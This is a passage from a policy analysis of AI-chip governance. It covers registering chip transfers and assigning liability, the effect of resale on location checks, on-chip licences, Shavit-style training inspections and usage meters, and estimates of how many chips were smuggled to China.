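If the seller's word were enough to record a transfer, a smuggler could report a sale of 500 H100s to a respectable university, ship them elsewhere and have no further responsibility for them. The university might not find out until an inspector came to count the chips.

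If a register accepted the buyer's word alone, a thief could register stolen chips as a purchase. An honest buyer might also forget to report a purchase, leaving the seller responsible for chips it no longer had. A check on a chip can confirm that it is in the buyer's server, but the seller can't easily prove that it no longer has the chip, because an empty data hall doesn't rule out storage elsewhere.

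Having both the seller and the buyer confirm a transfer still doesn't detect a pair who lie together. To catch them, Belfield proposes random audits and in-person inspections along the supply chain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) also recommends combining a chip registry with random inspections.

Belfield would also assign responsibility for a diverted chip to its latest holder, to give every company in the chain a reason to prevent diversion. This works best if the seller remains the holder until the buyer confirms receipt, not just until the chip ships. The seller then has a reason to choose a reliable carrier, check that the buyer exists and call the buyer if the confirmation is late.

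A buyer could also abuse the rule by refusing to confirm receipt of chips already running in its data centre in order to get a discount. The seller should therefore be able to submit the signed delivery note after the deadline and ask an official to decide.

A company that is missing a chip should have to explain what happened and provide evidence. A company whose truck was robbed hasn't diverted anything, and if it faced the same penalty as a smuggler, it would have little reason to report the robbery. A fair rule would punish companies that stay silent or file false reports, and be much more lenient with those that promptly report a loss.

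Shell companies are harder to deal with. A smuggler could set one up, have it confirm the transfer of all 500 H100s, move them abroad and dissolve the company. The last recorded holder would then have no staff or money. To discourage this, the previous holder should remain liable for a year or so if it made no serious attempt to check the buyer.

A refundable deposit is another option, but it suits new chips better than old ones. With a 5% deposit, the first owner of a $10,000 A100 would pay $500, and the register would return $100 a year to whoever held the chip. After five years nothing would be left to forfeit, just when a chip may be most likely to change hands. To avoid this, the register would have to hold back the final instalment until somebody proved that the chip had been scrapped.

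### The A100 cluster among three buyers

Suppose that the A100 cluster had been in a register all along, and that its seller divides the 9,600 accelerators among three buyers. All the trucks arrive on 1 March 2027, and the buyers have 14 days to confirm. By 15 March the register contains these figures:

| | In the seller's notice | Confirmed by the buyer | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 6,000 | 5,976 | 24 |
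| Second buyer | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Third buyer | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Total | 9,600 | 9,576 | 24 |

The seller's account has to balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{confirmed transfers} - \text{scrapped} - \text{still on site}$$

The seller received no new A100s, scrapped none and reports none left on site, so the result is 9,600 + 0 − 9,576 − 0 − 0 = 24, or 0.25% of the lot.

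*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a forum post on compute governance, names nuclear material as a precedent for this kind of accounting. Nuclear operators also compare what they should have with what they find, but they have to weigh and sample much of their material, so small differences can be measurement errors. Accelerators can be counted individually, so a difference of 24 means that either the records are wrong or 24 accelerators are somewhere else.

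As the last confirmed holder, the seller has to explain the difference. Thirty days would be a reasonable limit, which would make the deadline 14 April. The first buyer has to give the seller its delivery note and a list of what it unpacked. Because the register tracks individual chips, both companies know which 24 to look for.

Each node in the cluster has eight A100s, so the 24 could be three whole nodes. If the seller's records show that they were, the likeliest cause is that somebody left three nodes behind or put them on the wrong truck. If the 24 came from 24 different nodes, it is more likely that technicians removed faulty GPUs over the years without telling the register. The possible explanations lead to different people:

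| Where the 24 are | Evidence | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| In the seller's old hall | The seller reads out their serial numbers there | The seller, which returns them to storage in the register |
| With the second or third buyer | A recount | That buyer, once it confirms them |
| With the first buyer, which overlooked or denies them | The delivery note, seal numbers and an inspection | The first buyer |
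| Lost or stolen on the way | The carrier's records and a police report | The seller, until somebody finds them |
| Gone before the sale | Old repair and warranty records | The seller, for failing to report the earlier transfer |

The second explanation could have legal consequences. The second buyer's 2,400 A100s have a combined TPP of 11,980,800, just under the 12 million licence threshold in BIS's November rule. The 24 extra A100s in the three misplaced nodes would bring the total to 12,100,608, and the buyer could then need a licence if it rented all its capacity to companies from embargoed countries.

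If nobody has explained the difference by 14 April, the register should mark the 24 A100s as "missing" and notify the regulator. Other companies would then get a warning if somebody offered them an accelerator with one of those serial numbers. At 2,500 dollars apiece the A100s are worth 60,000 dollars, so a fine has to be well above that to deter a seller from diverting them on purpose.

An audit alone would probably not have found the gap. Belfield argues that inspectors needn't check every chip, because a data centre for a frontier training run needs a great many of them. Suppose an inspector picks 60 of the first buyer's 6,000 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those accelerators. If *m* of the 6,000 are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

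$$1-\left(1-\frac{60}{6000}\right)^{m}$$

For *m* = 600 this is more than 99%, so Belfield is right about large diversions, but for *m* = 24 it is only 21%. The inspector also has to choose accelerators from the register, because choosing from the machines on the floor would never turn up a missing one.

The matching software is useful to a regulator with few staff, because in this example 9,576 transfers would close without an official looking at them. Someone would still have to investigate the other 24, and if the regulator never did, reports would soon become careless. Convergence Analysis describes BIS as severely underfunded and doubts it could enforce a registration policy without more money. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international funding and technical help for countries that can't pay for such work.

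### Small resellers and small sales

If the third buyer is a broker, it may sell its 1,200 A100s in lots of eight, which would require 150 notices. At five minutes each, these would take twelve and a half hours. That is tolerable for stock worth about three million dollars, provided the broker can upload a spreadsheet instead of filling in 1,200 forms. A repair shop that sells two cards a month would find the notices much more annoying.

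Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility of exempting small-scale consumers, partly to protect their privacy. If the exemption covered any sale of up to eight accelerators, a smuggler could buy 1,200 in 150 exempt sales. The limit should instead apply to the total a buyer and its affiliates acquire in a year. The seller should also keep the order number of each exempt sale, so that an investigator who later finds one of those chips in a large cluster can trace it from the last recorded sale.

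### Changes that are not ordinary sales

In a lease, the lessee confirms that the chips have arrived and is responsible for them until the owner confirms their return. In a sale and leaseback, the chips stay where they are, but the finance firm should check that they exist before it becomes their registered owner.

Short cloud rentals don't belong in the register. A data centre with 6,000 accelerators rented by the hour could generate up to 144,000 entries a day, all with the same operator. It makes more sense for cloud companies to report very large jobs separately, as Belfield and others propose.

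When a repairer replaces a faulty GPU, the register needs two entries, one for the faulty GPU going to the repairer and one for the replacement going to the customer. The customer remains responsible for the faulty GPU until the repairer confirms its transfer. If the repairer later supplies that GPU to someone else, the next entry links the new customer to the original one.

When an owner scraps a chip, an inspector or a licensed recycler should check the chip's identity and then confirm that its register entry can be closed. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could report 500 H100s as scrapped and sell them untracked. The recycler could lie too, so a regulator should look closely at any report that a company has destroyed hundreds of valuable, working chips.

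Bankruptcy can leave the last recorded holder with no staff to answer questions about its chips. The administrator should become responsible for the chips on appointment and count them within, say, 30 days. If a lender repossesses a rack, the administrator acts as the seller and the lender as the buyer. Any chips missing from the first count went missing before the administrator took over, and the former managers should have to explain them.

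A merger may change thousands of register entries even though no chips move. If one company absorbs another, the absorbing company can submit the merger certificate and take over the other's entries, including its unexplained chip losses. If an investor buys all the shares in a data centre company, the registered owner and operator stay the same, but their ultimate parent changes. Different export rules could then apply to every H100 in the building if the investor is Chinese. The register should therefore link each company number to its ultimate parent and require an update when control changes.

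### Who can look up a chip

Companies have good reasons to want a register kept private, since a complete list would show rivals how many H100s a company had bought and where it was expanding. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with information on companies' computing use would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, and that even an employee who left for a competitor could do damage. A register of who holds the chips would reveal less than records of how they are used, but it would still interest spies and competitors.

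Publishing the full register would let researchers and journalists compare it with what they saw, and would make it harder for a company to hide a large cluster. But the public could learn much of this from delayed totals for each country, without the names and addresses.

With a serial number and the seller's permission, a prospective buyer could use the register to check whether the seller is the current holder, whether anyone has reported the chip missing, and whether its history has gaps. The buyer needs little else, so earlier owners' names could stay hidden. Regulators would see the full entries for chips in their own countries and could request others during an investigation.

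Thieves would be most interested in shipments. A truck with ten racks from the A100 cluster carries 320 accelerators, worth 800,000 dollars at 2,500 dollars each, and is much easier to rob than a data centre. Only the seller, the buyer and a few officials should be able to see entries for chips in transit. For chips in service, the main database could list only a site number, and each national regulator could keep the street addresses in a separate system, so that a hacker would have to break into both to locate the chips.

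A hacker might also alter the register, for instance to make a stolen chip look like a legitimate purchase. The signed receipts help because the real seller and buyer have their own copies. The register's operator could also publish the root of a hash tree every day to expose later changes.

### Holders abroad who do not report

Convergence Analysis found American precedents for requiring American organisations to report transfers of certain sensitive goods, but none for enforcing reports of transfers between two foreign organisations. BIS could try to enforce such reports through the rules that already extend its authority to foreign-made chips, and cut off companies that refuse to comply. Convergence Analysis expects substantial objections from American allies, who may not want the US government to keep a list of every H100 in their countries. A shared register in which each country keeps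 its own full entries would be easier for them to accept.

The threat of losing supplies works on companies that want to buy new chips, but it has much less effect on a company that buys old A100s from brokers and expects never to deal with Nvidia. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the think tank IAPS, estimates that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once chips are in China. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying firmware updates to those who don't comply, but an A100 can keep working with its existing firmware.

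The liability rule can still affect such sales through the seller. If a dealer in Frankfurt ships 800 H100s to a company that never confirms the transfer, all 800 remain in the dealer's name. The dealer has to account for them and may lose its suppliers if it can't. Honest dealers would avoid buyers who refuse to use the register, or charge them more for the risk. A dealer willing to close after one profitable shipment would be harder to stop, and the last reliable entry for those H100s would be the dealer's warehouse in Frankfurt.

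## What a resale does to rules that depend on device histories

The 800 H100s that left the Frankfurt dealer's warehouse may still be running somewhere. Four technical mechanisms could help a government trace chips like these or limit what they do, but a sale can disrupt all four because each needs a record of who holds which chip. Servers can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A chip could stop working when its licence runs out. Inspectors could compare traces in a chip's memory with its operator's account of what it trained, and a meter could count how much computing it has done. Companies already use location checks on some chips, but the other three mechanisms are only proposals.

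### How timing bounds a chip's location

In location verification, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that whatever signed it is nearby. GPS would work less well, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

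If *t* is the time between the server's message and the reply, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The 2 is there because the signal has to travel both ways. If a server in Singapore receives a reply from an H100 in Johor after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through ordinary optical fibre, in which light is about a third slower. The H100 can't be in Shenzhen, but it could be in Johor, Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

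A dishonest operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out, a delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, which would look suspicious. Delays in an honest chip have the same effect. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres to its maximum possible distance from the server, unless the server knows the shortest time signing can take and subtracts it.

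Tight bounds on a chip's location require servers close to the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, describes verifying that a chip stays within 50 miles (80 kilometres). A server could confirm that only if the reply arrived within about half a millisecond. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used Google's ordinary cloud servers, so the cost could be lower.

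The timing shows only that a particular key replied from a particular area. To detect diversion, someone also needs a list that links each chip's identity key to its holder and approved site.

### Chips in crates don't reply

A sale makes that list wrong. If a company in Johor lawfully sells 800 H100s to one in Texas and nobody updates the list, the servers will raise 800 false alarms. If the buyer is nearby in Johor, they will raise none, even though the sale may have needed a licence. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and its use. Timing checks only location, and a resale can change the user and use without moving the chip.

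Chips being sold are also usually switched off, and a chip without power can't reply. Suppose the company in Johor shuts down its H100s on 1 March and the Texan buyer starts them on 12 April. The timing server gets no replies for 42 days, which is long enough to ship the chips anywhere in the world. It can't distinguish an H100 in a crate from one running offline in Shenzhen. This is a serious weakness because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to investigations that Transformer cites.

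A chip register can partly solve this by recording why a chip has stopped replying and when it should start again. If the seller's notice names the site in Texas and a delivery date of 12 April, the servers can check whether the next replies come from that site, and an official can start asking questions on 13 April if none have arrived. A chip that stops replying without a notice deserves attention sooner. A broker's stock may stay in a warehouse for half a year, so someone has to visit and read the serial numbers.

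The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the costs of timing checks and physical inspections in 2026. According to the summary in CSET's *export controls*, timing checks are more cost-effective, and the best system would probably add a few inspections. This is convincing for chips running in data centres. To cover resale as well, regulators should direct most of those inspections at brokers' warehouses and overdue deliveries, where timing checks don't help.

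Even an on-time reply from Texas doesn't show that the H100s spent all 42 days in crates. Someone could have run them on an isolated network for a month on the way.

Location checks can also help an honest seller. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chip owners could use location reports as evidence that they haven't diverted their chips. A buyer who worries about an earlier export violation can't get that evidence from the chips themselves, but a company that has kept three years of signed replies to location checks from its data centre in Ohio can provide it.

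### Nvidia's tracking and its critics

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main commercial tool for these checks. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the location feature as optional software that would time messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere chips.

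On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a condition under which foreign AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds", will use a tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), a small share of the millions in existence. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips were still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

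The condition might not bind someone who buys a neocloud's old chips. Nvidia could require its customers to pass the condition on to their buyers, but it can inspect only the sites it knows about.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that tracking chips wasn't feasible at scale, that smugglers could route signals through proxies, and that the burden would fall on law-abiding companies. The objection about scale is much weaker now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with Google's operations, that Google was already tracking its own AI chips for security. Routing a reply through a proxy slows it down, which makes the chip seem farther away. A copied identity key is a more serious threat, and Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to address it.

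Hoefer is right that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and the timing would be the same in either case. Hoefer recommends tighter oversight of resellers instead of tracking, but oversight and tracking work better together. A reseller's records show who should have the chip, and the timing shows whether it is roughly where that holder says it is.

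Tracking would burden honest companies, and Nvidia and the Act's supporters disagree about how much smuggling it would prevent. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October Nvidia called the known diversion of controlled American products insignificant. That is hard to reconcile with the prosecution over servers and technology worth $2.5 billion, although those charges are still unproven. Transformer reports a concern that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. They might also buy used chips. If tracking is compulsory only on new chips, old ones without it could become more valuable, particularly to people who want to avoid the checks.

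### Licences that run out on the chip

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country but can't stop it working there. A licence checked on the chip could. Unlike an export licence, which authorises a transaction, it would be a small file that the chip needs in order to run. The scheme could work like this:

1. The chip produces a signed request with its identity, a meter reading of its hours of operation and a random number.
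2. The holder sends the request to a licensing authority, which could be a regulator or the chip maker.
3. The authority checks the holder and signs permission for, say, another 2,000 hours.
4. The chip verifies the signature and runs until the hours are used up. It then stops, or slows down so much that it is useless for training.

Counting hours of operation is better than using an expiry date, because a chip that has been switched off for months may have no reliable clock. The random number prevents the holder from loading the same permission twice.

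No government requires such licences. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would require less. IAPS's earlier paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* also considered remotely locking or slowing chips that were misbehaving or in a restricted place. Nvidia has publicly rejected a "kill switch" in its chips, and foreign buyers may well agree, since a licence would let another country's government decide whether their data centre keeps running.

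The authority needs to know who currently holds each chip, so a sale raises the question of who may renew its license. Suppose a cloud company goes bankrupt and its administrator sells 800 H100s, each with 500 licensed hours left. The buyer runs them day and night, and after three weeks they all stop. The authority's records still name the bankrupt company, whose staff have left. If it takes two weeks to resolve this, the buyer loses about 800,000 dollars in rent at August's price of nearly 3 dollars per chip-hour.

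The right to renew a chip's licence should probably belong to the confirmed holder in the register. If it belonged to whoever controls the chip, a thief could renew too. If it stayed with the original licensee, an honest buyer would depend on a seller who has already been paid. When the buyer confirms delivery, the authority could cancel the seller's remaining hours and issue a temporary 500-hour licence while it checks the buyer.

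A temporary licence carries some risk. At 40% of an H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 800 chips could perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations in 500 hours. Based on the figures in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), DeepMind used almost exactly that much to train its language model Chinchilla in 2022. Training the largest models now takes far more, so the authority could reasonably accept the risk to avoid leaving honest buyers with chips they can't use.

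If the authority withdrew the seller's licence for misconduct, the buyer should need approval before the sale. Otherwise a banned company could sell its H100s to a sister company and continue operating through it. A buyer who confirmed the purchase before the ban should be able to renew its licence based on its own record, because otherwise anyone who bought a used accelerator would risk being punished for what the seller did later.

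A dishonest seller could also secretly sell the chips and remain the registered holder. The buyer in Shenzhen would email the renewal requests to the seller, who would obtain the licences and email them back. To prevent this, the authority could demand a fresh location reply with each request. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists a related approach, geofencing, which limits what a chip does outside set boundaries. Neither measure would stop someone who had copied the chip's key or disabled the licence check in a laboratory.

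Accelerators that shipped without a licence check, including those in the A100 cluster, would keep running too. For newer chips, the licensing authority would have to last as long as the hardware. If a chip maker stopped issuing licences for a generation it no longer sold, it could suddenly end the used market in those chips.

### Shavit's inspections of training runs

A regulator may want to know what a chip has done as well as whether it is allowed to run. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware and look the same from outside, so Shavit's paper proposes that inspectors check a sample of chips against the operator's own records.

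The chip's firmware briefly pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model's are spread over many chips. The host processor saves the copy to the operator's storage, while the firmware records a hash of it. The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

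The operator also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the full weights from various stages of the run. Training is nearly repeatable, so it should be very hard to invent a different run that ends with the same weights.

An inspector then picks chips at random from a directory of chip owners and, for each one, checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for physical tampering. The operator has to supply a transcript that explains each hash, but the inspector never sees the raw data. The two sides rerun short stretches of the training on a computing cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection, and check that the results come close to the recorded weights.

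Nobody has deployed this scheme. Its hardest part is detecting forged transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem in 2023. Other researchers had already shown ways to fool an earlier method for a similar but easier task.

### A sample can't include a chip that isn't listed

Shavit's sampling is efficient because catching a single chip from a forbidden run is enough. Suppose *k* of the *C* chips in the directory take part in a run, each chip saves an average of *f* snapshots a day, and an inspection looks back over *m* days. If inspectors examine *n* chips over the length of the run, their chance of finding at least one incriminating snapshot is

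$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{C}\left(1-e^{-fm}\right)\right)^{n}$$

The fraction *k*/*C* is the chance of picking a chip that took part, and the inner bracket is the chance that this chip saved a snapshot in those *m* days. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, the inner bracket is about 95%.

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 314 H100s one year at full speed. If the directory lists 100,000 chips, inspectors need to examine 771 of them (less than 1%) in that year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

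The formula counts only listed chips. If the operator bought half of the 314 H100s second-hand and nobody entered them in the directory, *k* falls to 157 and the chance drops from 90% to 68%. If none of the 314 are listed, both *k* and the chance are zero, even if inspectors examine all 100,000 listed chips.

A secret sale of listed chips is easier to detect. Shavit's inspection includes a check that the owner still has the chip, and the seller can't produce one it has sold. If the seller had secretly sold 314 of 100,000 chips, an inspector who asked to see 771 randomly chosen chips would have a 91% chance of asking for at least one that had been sold. The inspector would then know that a chip was missing and who had to explain it, but the unknown buyer would have the chip's stored hashes.

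Shavit accepts that the directory would be incomplete at first. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. That is probably true for frontier training, but CoreWeave's contract into 2029 suggests they will stay useful for a long time. Until they wear out, they limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect.

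### The buyer has the chip and the seller has the transcript

After a sale, the evidence that Shavit's scheme needs is in three places. The buyer has the chip and its stored hashes. The copies of the weights were on the seller's disks, which the seller has probably erased. The seller has the transcript, if it still exists.

A resale can make an innocent buyer look guilty. An H100 that the seller used for 10,000 hours, or about 417 days, has around 42 hashes from that period. An inspector who finds them in the buyer's data centre will ask for transcripts that the buyer never had. Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, so the scheme needs a way to distinguish buyers who lack the transcripts from those who are withholding them.

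The seller has little reason to help. A transcript contains many copies of a large model's full weights, and each copy may take up terabytes. The buyer also can't tell from a hash alone whether it came from a small, legal experiment or from part of a huge, forbidden run.

A final inspection before the seller shuts down the chips would solve most of this. The seller would match every stored hash with a transcript, and the inspectors would test a sample. The register would then record the number of the last snapshot before the sale, for example 42, and the buyer would be responsible only for snapshots from 43 onwards. The seller could deposit the transcripts with its other logs before erasing anything. One transcript covers all the chips in a run, so selling 1,000 H100s to 40 buyers doesn't require 1,000 transcripts.

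Shavit suggests either storing the hashes in the chip's permanent memory or sending them to a trusted server, which must confirm receipt before the chip can continue. Permanent memory suits a data centre with no outside connection, but a buyer who wants a completely clean chip might erase it. A server would keep the hashes through any reset and could add a reliable date, so it is the better choice for chips likely to be resold.

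Shavit would initially exempt some chips from logging, because accelerators also do work such as climate modelling and there is no simple way to distinguish that work from training. If a climate laboratory sold its exempt H100s to an AI start-up, the exemption would have to end with the sale. Before its first job, the start-up would have to install the logging firmware and prove this by attestation. Otherwise, it could delay installation until just before an inspection.

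For accelerators that can't attest, Shavit suggests permanently pairing each one with a host processor that can. A broker who sold A100s without their servers would break this pairing. There would then be no trustworthy log until someone paired each A100 with a new host and recorded the change.

If a bankrupt seller has deleted a transcript, no procedure can recover it, but researchers can sometimes learn about the training hardware from a published model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, a group called UnemploymentLabs found statistical traces in model weights that matched the number of processing units in particular Nvidia chips, 132 for Hopper and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. The group's method suggests which family of chips trained a model and roughly how many, but not where they were or how the developer got access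 to them. Two successive holders of the same H100s could leave the same traces, so a regulator can't use them to determine whether the seller or the buyer trained the model.

### Meters and sealed enclosures

A usage meter would be simpler than Shavit's scheme. It would count the operations a chip performs, or at least its busy hours, and sign the total on request. An inspector could compare the total with the work the operator had declared. Cloud companies already meter use for billing, but they control those records. A meter for regulators would have to be in hardware that the operator couldn't reset.

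The sealed enclosures proposed under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would each contain a second processor that could count operations and refuse work that broke an agreed rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a related control that would limit how many accelerators an operator can connect.

Resale affects the meter most when a regulator uses it to decide who did a large amount of computing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s for 10,000 hours each, at an average of 40% of their rated speed, and then sells them. They have performed

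$$1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the total is large enough to interest them.

The buyer then uses the chips for 2,000 hours at the same average speed, which adds about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who reads the meters finds 1.7 × 10²⁵. If nobody took a reading at the handover, all of it appears to be the buyer's, although the buyer did only a sixth of it. With a signed reading from the day of the sale, the inspector can subtract:

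$$\text{buyer's use} = \text{present reading} - \text{reading at handover}$$

Each chip should sign its own reading, together with its identity and a random number from the register. The random number prevents the seller from submitting an old reading, which would attribute some of the seller's use to the buyer. The seller takes this reading after the last job, before shutting down the machines. The buyer takes another when the chips first start, before the acceptance tests, because a day of testing at full load also adds to the total.

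The seller and the buyer both need to take a reading. If only the seller took one, the buyer would be answerable for any use during shipping. If only the buyer took one, it could run the chips for a month and then claim that the total on the meter was there on arrival. When the two readings differ, somebody used the chip in between. A difference of 10²⁰ operations on one H100, for example, means about 70 hours of work at the same average speed. Comparing the readings would expose the use of a chip on an isolated network during shipping, which location checks and ownership records can both miss.

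If the meter counts only hours, the handover reading is less useful because the inspector has to assume how heavily the chips were used. For example, 10,000 hours on each of 1,000 H100s could mean anything from 7 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% of rated speed to 2.1 × 10²⁵ at 60%, and these figures are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

Even an exact total doesn't show what the computing was for. The 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations could be one large training run or two years of answering chatbot users. A dishonest seller and buyer could also split a training run between them to hide that it exceeded 10²⁵ operations. The seller could train a model for 5,000 hours and then sell the 1,000 H100s together with the half-trained model, and the buyer could finish it in another 5,000 hours. Each would have used only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

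Shavit's transcripts could help here. Shavit would require each run to start from random weights that an inspector can reproduce from a short seed, so that operators can't pass off one long run as several short ones. A buyer who continued the seller's run couldn't produce such a seed for its starting weights. The rule would also have to make the buyer name the model it started from, and count both holders' computing together.

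Any rules in the second processor of a flexHEG case may have been written for the seller. If a laboratory with permission for a cluster of 10,000 chips sells them to a start-up, the start-up shouldn't inherit that permission. A limit on connections can also block a lawful buyer. Someone who buys 400 used H100s to add to 600 others may find that the used chips won't connect, because their rules allow connections only to the seller's machines. The authority should therefore cancel the old permissions and sign new ones for the buyer at each registered transfer. This would be tedious for a broker who holds the chips for a week, so brokers could skip it as long as they only store the chips.

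Nobody can measure the past use of a chip that never had a meter. The previous owner's billing records give an estimate if they survive, but the regulator would have to decide how much to trust them. If a chip does have a meter, someone with the chip and a good laboratory might still alter the recorded total, which is why the flexHEG proposals include an enclosure for the hardware.

The table compares the four mechanisms as of December 2026:

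| | Location verification | Licences on the chip | Shavit's inspections | Metering and flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips; no general legal duty | Proposal | Proposal, with open research problems | Proposal; cloud companies meter for billing |
| **Record it needs** | Identity keys, holders and approved sites | Current holder of each chip | Chip directory, snapshot hashes and training transcripts | Signed totals and dates of transfer |
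| **What a sale breaks** | The approved site goes out of date, and chips in crates can't reply | The buyer may be unable to renew | The chip and the transcript are in different hands | The seller's use appears to be the buyer's |
| **Repair** | Notice of transit with a deadline; inspections of warehouses | Renewal by the registered holder, with a temporary licence | Final inspection and deposit of transcripts | Signed readings by both parties at handover |
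| **What stays unrepaired** | Copied keys, and sales that don't move the chip | Chips without the check, and holders who disable it | Unlisted chips and deleted transcripts | Use before metering began, and the purpose of the computing |

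## Accelerators whose history is missing

Companies sold nearly all the accelerators now in use before any register existed. A government that opened a register in January 2027 would start with millions of chips that had already been running for years, and would have to decide what to do about the ones that nobody can account for.

### The size of the unregistered stock

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its sales estimates for 2022 to 2025 add up to about 20.7 million accelerators. Nvidia accounts for 9.5 million of these, including about 0.9 million A100s and 4.3 million H100s or H200s. Google accounts for 5.7 million, Amazon for 3.5 million, and Huawei and AMD for the rest.

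Epoch AI infers the number of these chips from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. For the A100s, the low ends of the quarterly intervals add up to 0.69 million and the high ends to 1.16 million. The true range is narrower if errors in different quarters partly cancel out. The estimate leaves out every A100 sold in 2020 and 2021 and doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

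The stock has grown since then. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

For most rules, capacity matters more than the number of chips, because one B200 can do the work of about eight A100s. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. A100s made up 4% of the chips but 1.4% of the capacity.

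Ownership is concentrated, which would make a first round of declarations easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. The remaining 29%, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to an unknown number of holders. Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

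These figures are a poor substitute for a register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are or who uses them. Because it starts from manufacturers' sales, it would probably still list the A100 cluster as the hyperscaler's after a broker had sold it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. That error is larger than the central estimate of the total computing power smuggled to China.

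### How many chips smugglers have diverted

CNAS produced the estimate on which later ones build. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and concluded that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods and compares all three results:

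| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's first method starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted. Epoch discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the discounted figure by its estimate of the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a central guess of 25%. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

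That 25% is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note.

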